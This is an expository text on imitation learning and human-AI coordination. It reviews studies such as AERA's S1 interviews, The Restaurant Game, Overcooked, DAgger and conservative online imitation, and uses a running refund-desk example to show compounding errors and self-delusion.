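A system can also learn how to run tests from recordings of people running them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents by behavioural cloning on the actions of an expert program. The expert worked with five variables whose effects on one another changed in every episode. It first set each variable in turn to see what happened to the others, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

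In the training episodes, D never affected E. The agent then set the variables itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It could not have recalled this link from training, but it discovered it through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, the agent was told which five were relevant and learned to test only those, including in combinations it had never seen.

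This worked when the recordings contained experiments and their results, and the agent could experiment for itself after training. In follow-up tests, merely observing the new system was not enough. The researchers also had a practically unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations, and the systems were small, with no feedback loops. The researchers don't claim that watching is as good as learning by doing.

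Explanations also helped in harder tasks, such as one where agents had to pick up an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, without knowing which of these counted. Agents learned better when training also required them to predict a written explanation of each result. In another version, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three ways, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards alone which mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a language model, Chinchilla, four worked examples of such experiments. It could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

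A spoken remark could do the same for the refund recording, in which every large request came from a new customer. If the clerk says "that's over a hundred, so she has to see it", the system has evidence for the "large" rule that the actions alone don't provide. To learn how to experiment, though, the system would need recordings of people finding something out. For example, a clerk whose customer's card is rejected might try a second card, and then a second card reader, to locate the fault. Recordings of routine refunds wouldn't include this method, however many there were.

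## Agents that learned a role by watching two people

A supervisor, unlike a card reader, responds differently to different clerks, so a system that takes over the clerk's job has to learn how to work with a person as well as how to use the shop's software.

### Why a partner makes the task harder

In joint work, the result of one person's action depends on what the other person does. If a₁ is the clerk's action and a₂ is the supervisor's, the probability that the clerk's action leads to state s′ is

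p(s′|s,a₁) = Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂|s,a₁) T(s′|s,a₁,a₂).

Here π₂ is the supervisor's policy, T gives the probability of each result once both have acted, and the sum runs over all the supervisor's possible actions. If only one supervisor appears in the recording, a learner can easily mistake p for a fixed property of the shop, when it partly reflects that supervisor's habits.

Suppose a refund request is worth 10 to the shop if the supervisor approves it, and −10 if the supervisor turns it down, because the customer has then waited for nothing. Refusing the customer at once is worth 0. If the supervisor approves 90% of such requests, passing one on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8. If the supervisor approves only 40%, with the same software and refund rules, passing one on is worth −2, so the clerk should refuse.

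Joint work also depends on timing. Asking "Shall I pay this one?" helps when the supervisor is free but interrupts when the supervisor is halfway through a sentence. A system that learned the right words but not when to say them would be hard to work with.

A recording of one pair also doesn't show which of their habits the job requires. After years of working with the clerk, the supervisor may say only "fine" and rely on the clerk to know which request that refers to. The supervisor may not use this shorthand with a machine.

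### The mock television interviews

S1, the AERA agent that learned to conduct interviews, faced all of these problems. Nivel and colleagues had two people talk through a virtual version of a video call. Each saw the other as an animated figure behind a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones picked up their speech. One program transcribed the speech and timed each word to within about a tenth of a second. Another tracked pitch and marked where sound began and ended, to within 16 to 32 milliseconds. S1 received all this data as a live stream.

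One person interviewed the other. Once S1 could predict all the major types of event, it took over either person's figure and continued the interview with the other person. The researchers ran two experiments. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues give the approximate lengths of the test sessions in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The interviewer has the interviewee move objects | The interviewer asks how to recycle objects |
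| Who speaks | The interviewer | Both |
| Objects | Five cubes and spheres, red or blue | A can, two bottles, a box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
| Language | A few sentence fragments | 100 words in many sentence patterns |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Test sessions | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors reported | None | None |

In the first experiment, S1 learned to give an instruction in two parts. As interviewer, it would say "take a blue cube", wait for the other person to pick one up, and then say "put it there" while pointing at a place on the desk. It started with models of how to move objects with its own hand and learned that it could also get an object moved by asking. It also learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. S1 took "it" to mean the object most relevant to its current goals, normally the one somebody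 had just picked up.

The second experiment needed about 480 times as much observation as the first. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the sentences, which could combine words in far more ways than the fragments in the first experiment. S1 started with no grammar. It learned to ask questions as interviewer, such as whether making a plastic bottle or a glass one releases more greenhouse gases, and to answer them as interviewee. It could also hold up an object and call it "this", look towards whatever the other person was pointing at, and take turns without long silences.

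The most interesting result is that S1 seems to have learned that interviewers interrupt to keep an interview within its time limit, as a system that forms causal hypotheses should. In some of the sessions S1 watched, the interview had a time limit, and the interviewer cut the interviewee short as the limit approached. When S1 took over as interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately answered the first questions slowly, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. A policy that had only learned to interrupt near the end might have let the early answers run on. However, this was a single planned test.

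### Comparing the timing

To compare S1 with the people it had watched, the researchers used t-pattern analysis, a method that finds events which follow one another in the same order and at similar intervals more often than chance would explain. It starts with pairs of events. Suppose that during a ten-minute interview, the interviewer asks ten questions and the interviewee nods ten times. If the nods came at random, any given second would have about a 1.7% chance of containing one. The chance of finding a nod one to two seconds after at least three of the ten questions would be about 1 in 2,000, which is the threshold that Nivel and colleagues used for most of their analysis. For at least four questions, it would be about 1 in 67,000, so the question and nod would count as a pattern. The method builds longer patterns by treating that pair as a single event and looking for other events that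 regularly come before or after it.

The most frequent pattern was a question followed by an answer, and its timing was similar whether two people were talking or S1 had taken either role. The researchers also found a sequence of 49 events that occurred in the same order and at similar intervals in all three conditions. It covered 77% of the conditions' combined time.

The two people still produced more complex patterns with each other than either did with S1, which had a smaller range of behaviour. S1 also took its turns slightly more slowly in the second experiment. Nivel and colleagues explain that S1's models were simpler than the behaviour it had watched but achieved the same goals.

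The analysis is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of the interview. It is weaker evidence that S1 had learned what the conversation was about, because the method compares when people ask, answer, point and look. A wrong answer at the right moment would fit the pattern as well as a correct one. A structured interview also has a regular rhythm no matter who conducts it.

### How much the clean record shows

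A 15-minute test contains about 100 turns at the second experiment's pace of 8,000 turns in 20 hours. By the 3/n rule, a test of that length with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% per turn, or 12 errors an hour. If half of those turns belonged to the human partner, S1 had about 50 chances to make a mistake, and the bound rises to about 6%. For the first experiment, ten minutes at the observed pace is about 68 turns, which gives a bound of about 4% if all of them count.

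*About Understanding*, a later paper by Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, contradicts the earlier claim that S1 performed with no mistakes. It reports four grammatical errors in S1's 73 utterances in the experimental data, a rate of 5.5%. With so few utterances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%. The errors were minor and don't undo the achievement, and the paper reports none in the other skills, such as pointing and turn-taking.

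The rule for ending observation may also have inflated the result. In the second experiment, S1 watched until it could perform either role without mistakes, according to the conference paper by Nivel and colleagues. If researchers test an agent repeatedly and stop at the first error-free session, they will sometimes stop because the agent was lucky. An agent that makes errors on 3% of its turns has a 22% chance of completing 50 turns without an error, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A fair test would use new sessions recorded after the decision to stop.

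The test conditions were also favourable to S1 in several ways:

- **The partner was familiar.** S1 conversed with one of the two people it had watched. They were also developers of the system, at least in the first experiment. OpenAERA's *AERA Demos*, a page of videos from the project, names the pair as Kris and Eric, which are the first names of Thórisson and Nivel.
- **The dialogue was correct.** The pair improvised and made occasional slips, but every answer matched its question. The conference paper concedes that incorrect language would have pushed the observation time well above 20 hours.
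- **The input was clean.** The speech recogniser heard many words that nobody had said, so the researchers discarded any word outside the list of 100.
- **The goals came from the designers.** Besides categories and basic models, S1's seed contained one top-level goal for the interviewer and four for the interviewee. In the second experiment, its starting models rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak and the interviewee for speaking.

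None of this would hold for long at a refund desk, where customers mumble, clerks contradict themselves and supervisors are sometimes away. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to other people because its two partners followed no script, but they didn't test S1 with anyone new. The conference paper also compares S1 only with the two people, not with a simpler program that replays suitable exchanges, so it is hard to tell how much of S1's success required causal models.

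S1's readiness to take over also depended mainly on how well it predicted. Thórisson and colleagues call prediction the crudest evidence of understanding, because it can rest on correlations. Their other three tests are whether a system can achieve goals, explain what happens and recreate it. They think S1 passed the tests of prediction and goals but only partly passed the other two.

No independent team appears to have published a replication. The videos let anyone check how S1 behaved in selected sessions, but a replication would need new people, a new topic and someone outside the project to count the errors. The later AERA experiments on learning by analogy used a simulated robot arm, so they don't show whether the interview result can be replicated.

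### Thousands of customers and waitresses

S1 watched one pair for a long time, whereas The Restaurant Game, an online game from the MIT Media Lab, recorded thousands of pairs for about ten minutes each. Two strangers played a customer and a waitress in a virtual restaurant, with only a vague aim such as having dinner or earning money. Players could type anything and pick up almost any object. Orkin and Roy (2007), in *The Restaurant Game*, analysed 5,200 games from the first four months. The average game contained 85 physical actions and 40 lines of dialogue.

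The recordings showed much more variety than the interviews. Some customers stole the cash register. A waitress who found no cocktail on offer might carry a bowl of fruit from the kitchen to the bar and use the blender. The fruit bowl was only a decoration, but waitresses who picked it up put it on a table 63% of the time, and the recordings contained 37 accompanying conversations that a scriptwriter would probably not have thought of.

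Orkin and Roy first tried to learn what normally happens by counting. Their model estimates the probability of an action from the few actions before it:

P(action | earlier actions) = (games with the earlier actions, then this one) / (games with the earlier actions).

For example, if customers sit down and look at a menu in 3,000 games, and eat immediately afterwards in 1,000 of those, the probability of eating next is 0.33. Multiplying these probabilities across a whole game measures how typical the game is. The researchers built a similar model for words.

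They trained these models on 4,800 games and tested them on 300 others, which ten people had rated from 1 to 7 for how closely they resembled a real restaurant visit. The models' scores correlated with the ratings at 0.58. With a suitable cut-off, the models correctly identified 75% of the games people found typical and 73% of those they found odd. This is a reasonable test of whether a system can recognise normal behaviour, but judging a game is easier than playing a role in one.

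The models worked better when Orkin and Roy kept the customer's and waitress's actions in separate sequences than when they merged them into one sequence ordered by time. The two players often do unrelated things at the same moment, such as reading a menu and clearing a table, and merging the sequences makes reading the menu look like a reason for clearing the table. A learner needs to know which of its partner's actions matter, and the order of events alone is a poor guide to that.

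Jeff Orkin eventually had people supply this information. In *Defense Abridged* (2013), a summary of his thesis, he says he first spent a couple of years on automatic methods. These made progress, but they filtered out most of the interesting behaviour because it was too rare for them to learn. From 2010 he hired seven annotators, who spent 415 hours labelling 1,000 games, or about 25 minutes per game, at a total cost of around 3,000 dollars. They marked events, attitudes such as rudeness, and links between distant actions, such as an order for steak and the arrival of the steak. Orkin then spent two weeks sorting 18,000 lines of dialogue into groups with similar meanings.

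The finished AI waitress compares what has happened so far with the labelled games, finds a similar one and proposes the next action from it. It then checks that action for conflicts. If the customer ordered steak and the retrieved game continues with pie, the system rejects the pie and tries again. AERA might never connect the order with the steak, because in social interaction it stores events for only five seconds. The annotators' links span the whole meal, but people had to understand the scene to make them.

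The links also make the waitress easier to direct. Orkin got her to sell more by favouring games that annotators had labelled as upselling and by adding two rules: no main course until the customer has ordered a starter, and no bill until the customer has ordered dessert. A manager could change a refund system's behaviour in the same way.

In Orkin's main test with people, players spoke to the waitress, and the system showed them a list of sentences they might have meant. Players found a sentence with the right meaning 29% more often when the full system used the context of the meal than when the list depended only on the recognised speech. Knowing what usually happens next therefore helped the system interpret what players said. The test didn't measure how often the waitress did the right thing in response. Players in a separate group discussion said the game followed their lead more than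 a scripted drama did, though the drama captivated most of them.

According to Robohub's *Robots Delight*, another team's robots learned to be a shopkeeper and a travel agent purely from examples of people interacting, without hand-labelling. To answer a customer's question such as "how much does this package cost?", the robot must identify which package they are discussing. The team grouped remarks that tended to occur in the same conversations, much as a shopping website groups products that people buy together, and used the groups to work out the current topic.

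### Pairs of people in a virtual playroom

In 2020 and 2021, DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, applied imitation learning to joint behaviour on a much larger scale. Its first paper on this, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), describes a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture, where two people moved around as animated figures. The "setter" turned a prompt into a request or question, such as asking the other person to lift something or say what colour an object was, and the "solver" had to respond. The researchers recorded more than 600,000 of these episodes.

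The agent received images and text and produced movements and words. It learned partly by behavioural cloning and partly by practice. Practising with real people throughout training would have been impractical, so another learned agent took the human's place. As in GAIL, a classifier rewarded behaviour that looked like the recordings. Agents trained this way, with additional exercises such as checking whether a sentence matched the scene, behaved better than agents that had only cloned the recorded actions.

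*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) dropped the practice and relied on behavioral cloning plus additional training that needs no labels. The resulting agent, MIA, succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who weren't trying to trick it.

The figures for MIA and S1 measure different things, though MIA's look worse. MIA was tested with people who made requests about a room full of objects, and each request could take many movements to carry out. S1 was tested with a developer of its own system and a handful of objects on one topic. MIA's success rate is probably closer to what a shop should expect from a system that learned by imitation and has to serve any customer, but one failure in four would be far too many for refunds.

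DeepMind's agents, unlike AERA, also had no explicit hypotheses to inspect. If MIA brought the wrong toy, its developers could not look up the rule that had led it to do so.

### Overcooked and the trouble with perfect partners

S1, the AI waitress and MIA all used recordings to learn a role. A recording can also teach a system what its partner is likely to do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll and colleagues, tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in cramped kitchens. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They share the reward for each soup. The kitchens are simple, but the cooks easily get in each other's way.

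A common way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in games like chess, where an opponent's mistakes can't hurt an agent that plays perfectly. In a cooperative game, however, two copies can settle on a way of playing that works between them but that no person would guess.

Suppose a kitchen has a ring-shaped corridor, and two cooks serve 10 soups if they go round it in the same direction but only 2 if they keep blocking each other. One agent always goes clockwise. Another first watches which way its partner goes and then follows, so the pair serves 9 soups.

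| Agent | Soups with a partner who always goes clockwise | Average with people, half of whom go anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes clockwise | 10 | 6 |
| Watches, then follows | 9 | 9 |

Once all the copies in self-play go clockwise, an agent gains nothing by watching its partner, so self-play favours the first agent. The second agent works better with people, but it can learn that watching is useful only if some of its practice partners go the other way.

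Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and used behavioural cloning to build a model of human play. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this model as its partner. They kept half the recordings to build a separate model for testing, so the agent couldn't do well just by exploiting quirks of the model it had practised with.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test model. The researchers then ran a trial with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Overall, the agents that had practised with the human model scored higher with people than those trained by self-play or in a population of other agents, though the advantage varied by kitchen.

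This suggests that the system could also use the refund recording to build a model of the supervisor, then practise the clerk's job with that model before working with the real supervisor. The practice would only be as good as the model, though. The Overcooked model kept to the habits in its recordings and didn't adjust to a new partner as a person would. A model of one supervisor would also prepare the system only for that supervisor's habits.

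Agents may not need recordings of people to learn to cooperate. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied group of artificial partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each one. It did better with people in Overcooked than an agent that had practised with a cloned model of human play. The less skilled partners made mistakes and wasted time, which may have taught the agent to cope with people who do the same. However, this method needs a simulator and a reward. Overcooked has both, but the refund desk has no agreed reward, which is why the shop made the recording.

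### Working with somebody new

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on agents working with unfamiliar partners, often on unfamiliar tasks. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), by Jha and colleagues, varied the tasks instead of the partners. The researchers wrote programs that can generate billions of different coordination problems, and trained an agent on many of them with only one partner. The agent then worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did. An agent that trains in many kitchens can't rely on a private arrangement with its partner, as it could in a single kitchen, so it has to learn habits that are useful nearly everywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

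These agents learn to get along with people in general, but a refund clerk also learns about particular colleagues and remembers it the next day. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, point out that most methods in this field don't produce a model of the current partner that the agent can reuse in another task. They propose that the agent should learn the partner's capabilities, rather than what the partner wants or happens to have done.

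Their method, CE-CM, represents these capabilities as a list of yes-or-no values. After each shared task, the agent:

1. proposes several possible lists;
2. simulates how the two of them would have done the task if each list were true;
3. compares the simulations with what happened, and gives more weight to the lists that match;
4. plans the next task for both partners using its new estimate, but carries out only its own part.

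The difficulty is that people leave things undone for different reasons. Suppose a substitute supervisor has left three refunds of more than 500 dollars unapproved. Perhaps the supervisor's login doesn't allow approvals of that size, or perhaps the supervisor is being careful. The system starts with a 20% probability that the login doesn't allow it. If it assumes that a supervisor who could approve these refunds would approve 70% of them, then three refusals in a row would be unlikely, and Bayes' rule gives

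P(not able | three refusals) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) = 0.90.

But if the system assumes that an able supervisor would approve only 20%, the same three refusals give

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³) = 0.33.

In the first case, the system should send large refunds to somebody else. In the second, it should probably ask. The evidence about the supervisor is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on what the system expects people to do when they have a choice.

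Tisnikar and colleagues ran into this problem in Overcooked. The basic version of CE-CM compares the partner's behaviour with one good plan for each list of capabilities. It quickly identified the hidden capabilities of simulated partners, but people often play in ways that no single plan predicts. They collected 225 recordings from 15 people and tried a second version, which compares each recording with a varied set of plans. It estimated people's capabilities substantially better.

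The study with people was offline, so it shows that the second version interprets human behaviour more accurately, but it doesn't show whether people work better with it. The method also assumes that both partners share a goal the agent already knows, that the partner knows what both of them can do, and that every action has a predictable result. A new supervisor wouldn't know what the system can do, and a manager the system has never heard might have told them to cut refunds.

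## Errors that grow after the system takes over

A system can also fail even when the supervisor, software and refund rules are the same as in the recordings, because its own mistakes change the situations it faces. If the cloned clerk forgets to close one order before opening the next, the screen shows two open orders, which never happens in the recordings because the real clerk always closed the first. With no example to copy, the clone is more likely to make another mistake, perhaps paying the wrong customer, which leads to a situation even less like the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error, a distribution shift that the learner itself causes.

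### How the errors add up

Let T be the number of steps in an episode, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability, per step, that the clone departs from what the clerk does in the states the clerk visits. Tests on held-back recordings estimate ε. A limit on the extra cost of using the clone then follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the clerk.
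2. The chance that it makes at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε.
3. Nobody knows what it will do after a mistake, so in the worst case the whole episode goes wrong, at a cost of T.

Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the worst cost is 100, so the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow this fast in some problems.

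Errors can persist when each answer depends on the one before. Suppose a learner has to alternate between two tills and chooses by checking which one it used last. One slip puts it at the wrong till for that step and every later step, until another slip corrects the sequence. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, it slips an average of only 0.1 times in 100 steps, but it is at the wrong till for an average of 4.7 of them.

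The bound is much lower if mistakes are easy to put right. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the clerk takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the clone works for the first part of an episode and the clerk finishes it. Making the clone's part one step longer adds to the cost only if the clone makes a mistake at that step, and then by at most u. After T such extensions the clone is doing the whole job, so

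extra cost ≤ uTε.

If u is 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.1 instead of 10. If u is as large as T, the bound is still 10. At the refund desk, opening the wrong order has a small u because the clerk can close it again, while paying out on a forged receipt has a large u because the clerk can't get the money back.

However, ε in this second bound has to be the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches, and the clerk's recordings don't contain those states.

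### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect the missing examples:

1. The expert does the task, and the system trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert marks what they would have done in each state it reaches.
3. The system adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
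4. It repeats the second and third steps, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

After a number of DAgger rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. The proof assumes a suitable training loss and plenty of data in each round. ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy achieves over all the states collected. It may be higher than plain cloning's error rate, because the policy has to handle the situations that mistakes create as well as the normal work. Comparing 10 with 0.1 therefore somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage.

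DAgger worked well in practice. In one test, a person showed the learner how to steer a kart round a track floating in space. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad line. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because no example showed how to get away. When DAgger's policies reached the same position, the expert supplied the correct action, and the policies learned to escape. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 or so.

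Using DAgger at the refund desk would mean letting the early, bad policies serve real customers. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to keep control part of the time, with the expert's share shrinking each round, and in Mario this worked slightly better than handing over control all at once. A shop could also run the early rounds on a copy of its software with simulated customers, though these have the faults described earlier.

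### When longer tasks need not be harder

For years, many researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning is unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the ordinary loss, −log π(a|s), and proved that the learner's shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recorded episodes and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T doesn't appear, except that R may grow with it.

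The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by T to get the chance that an episode contains a mistake. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. Minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most probable. The chance of any departure during an episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the episodes are. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ at 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.85 for a 100-step task in which each step is worth up to 1. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles this bound to 1.7, whereas the older bound would quadruple.

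The result depends on three assumptions:

- The demonstrator's own policy is among the candidates.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state.
- One policy serves for every step, so a longer task doesn't need more candidates.

Under these conditions, querying the expert, as DAgger does, can't improve the worst-case guarantee, even if every mistake is easy to recover from. DAgger keeps its advantage when each step needs a separate policy and mistakes are easy to correct. It can also help when one step is very hard to copy but the next can correct any error, because the learner then only needs to learn the correction.

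Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's did not grow significantly as episodes became longer. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, it did grow, apparently because longer strings need a more complicated policy. Each clone had the same network design as its expert, which guaranteed that the first assumption held.

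There is no such guarantee with a real clerk. If even the best candidate disagrees with the clerk on a small share of steps, the T² penalty can return. A clerk who seems to act at random, as in the refund recording without sound, is also harder to copy. The main part of the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

### Why movements are harder to copy than clicks

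A clone can match a clerk's click exactly because there are only a few buttons, but a robot that packs returned goods chooses angles and forces from a continuous range, so it will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these slight errors can grow exponentially, even when the demonstrator moves smoothly and predictably and the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge quickly dies away. In the problems the paper constructs, the error after takeover is at least proportional to the error on the recordings times 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

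The trouble is that the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to corrections. Their simplest illustration has a deviation x from the intended path and a correction c:

next deviation = ±1.1x + c.

The learner can't tell from the recordings whether the sign is plus or minus, because the demonstrator never deviates. If the sign is plus, a correction of −1.1x removes the deviation completely. If it is minus, the same correction turns x into −2.2x at each step, and an error of one millimetre grows to more than 2.6 metres in ten steps. No correction that is a fixed multiple of x shrinks the deviation for both signs.

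This toy machine is unstable by itself. The machines in the main theorem are stable, so a policy that did nothing would be safe, but it would fail to copy the demonstrator.

In a simulation of one such machine, the clone's error on recordings held back from training fell throughout training, while its performance after it took over got worse. Random movements did better than any of the trained policies. However, this is an extreme case that was designed to be hard.

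The main theorem covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state, keep no memory, and add the same randomness everywhere, which excludes some popular robot policies. In the same simulation, a policy that committed to four or eight actions at a time avoided exponential growth in error, which Simchowitz and colleagues attribute to the machine's stability during each run of actions. They also prove that when the machine is unstable, no method using recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

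Better recordings can also make simple cloning sufficient. If the demonstrator always steadies the machine, and their movements vary enough to cover the area around the intended path, the error grows only in proportion to T. A slightly shaky demonstrator who keeps recovering may therefore be a better teacher than a flawless one.

### When the same action has a new effect

All these results assume that actions do the same thing after the system takes over as they did in the recordings. If a software update swaps the "pay" and "refuse" buttons, a system that copies the clerk's clicks perfectly will make errors from the first request.

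*Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) tests agents after a change of this kind. Agents that copied the old actions without trying them out succeeded 24% of the time. Those that treated the old actions as suggestions, and could make three small trials before committing, succeeded 70% of the time. Working through the possible actions by trial alone did better, at 79%, because an outdated suggestion could waste a trial. With six trials, both trial methods always succeeded. After a known change to the software, testing the buttons afresh may work better than starting from the recording.

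### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

DAgger and the cloning guarantees also assume that each episode starts again from the beginning, but a shop never resets. A customer whom the system offends in the morning is still offended in the afternoon, and the supervisor remembers it too. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed for this situation. It learns while it works and can always ask the demonstrator for help.

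The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It uses a hypothesis only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all the more likely ones. For example, if α is 0.05 and four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the imitator uses only the first three.

It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these plausible hypotheses assigns to it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask. For one large refund, the three might predict:

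| | Pay | Pass on | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| What the imitator does | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If even one plausible hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking. When it does ask, the clerk decides. The chance of asking here is 0.3, so if hypothesis C is true, the customer gets paid with a probability of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.84, compared with 0.80 if the clerk had handled the request alone. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, no action can be more than 1 + 0.3, or 1.3, times as likely as it would be with the clerk alone. As the hypotheses come to agree, the imitator asks less often and behaves more like the clerk.

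Cohen and colleagues turned this into several guarantees. If w is the probability that the imitator gave the true hypothesis at the start, that hypothesis stays among the plausible ones for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. While it does, anything that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator, and this holds for events of any kind. Requests for help also become rarer, because

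expected sum of (chance of asking)³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the chance of asking must fall towards zero, though the questions may never stop completely.

The theorems are much less reassuring when applied to specific numbers. If there are two actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true hypothesis stays plausible with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit on how many times the system asks is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. A system that got 200 requests a day and asked about every one would still be within that limit after a billion years. There is also up to a 1% chance that the true hypothesis drops out, in which case the guarantee about unlikely events doesn't apply. Making α ten times smaller cuts that risk to 0.1% but raises the limit on asking a thousandfold.

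In a simulation, the method did far better than its worst case. A travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with 531,441 hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the simulated agent followed one of the imitator's hypotheses exactly.

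The method's main weakness is its assumption that one of the hypotheses correctly describes the demonstrator, which is unlikely when the demonstrator is a real clerk. Somebody also has to choose α without knowing w, and the demonstrator has to remain available. The guarantee about unlikely events holds only if everybody responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so it fails if the supervisor is stricter with a machine. The imitator also asks about any disagreement, even a trivial one such as whether the clerk would say "hello" or "good morning".

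The interruptions could tire the clerk. Cohen and colleagues describe a practical alternative by Hoque and colleagues (2021). The learner starts asking questions when its predicted error passes one threshold and keeps asking until the error falls below a lower one. This learner asks more questions in total but interrupts the clerk less often.

### Why a system's own actions are not evidence

The conservative imitator updates its hypotheses only on actions the demonstrator chose. This prevents an error that can arise even in a system that predicts the clerk perfectly.

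Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner that watches the expert but doesn't know where the prize is will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the learner has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, but its model still predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

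The same thing can happen with the silent refund recording, in which the supervisor agreed to 25 of the 100 large requests and the clerk paid exactly those. Suppose the clerk ticked a box marked "supervisor agreed" after each large payment. A clone that can't hear the supervisor pays a large refund at random, without authorisation, and then has to predict what the clerk would do next. Because the clerk always ticked the box after a large payment, the clone ticks it too, falsely recording that the supervisor agreed.

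The correction is to leave the system's own action out of the evidence. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the system observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

watching somebody else act: P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ,a)

acting oneself: P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o|θ,a).

P(a|θ) is the probability that a person who knew θ would take action a. It applies to the clerk's actions but not to the system's, because the system didn't know θ. If the clerk makes a large payment, the probability that the supervisor had agreed is 1, but if the system makes one, that probability is still 0.25.

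Ortega and colleagues also tried both updates on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner starts out thinking each machine is equally likely to be best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being best rises from 20% to 33% if it counts its own choice as evidence, and falls to 8% if it doesn't. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the learner that counted its own choices settled on a wrong machine twice. The learner that didn't count them tried more machines at first and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

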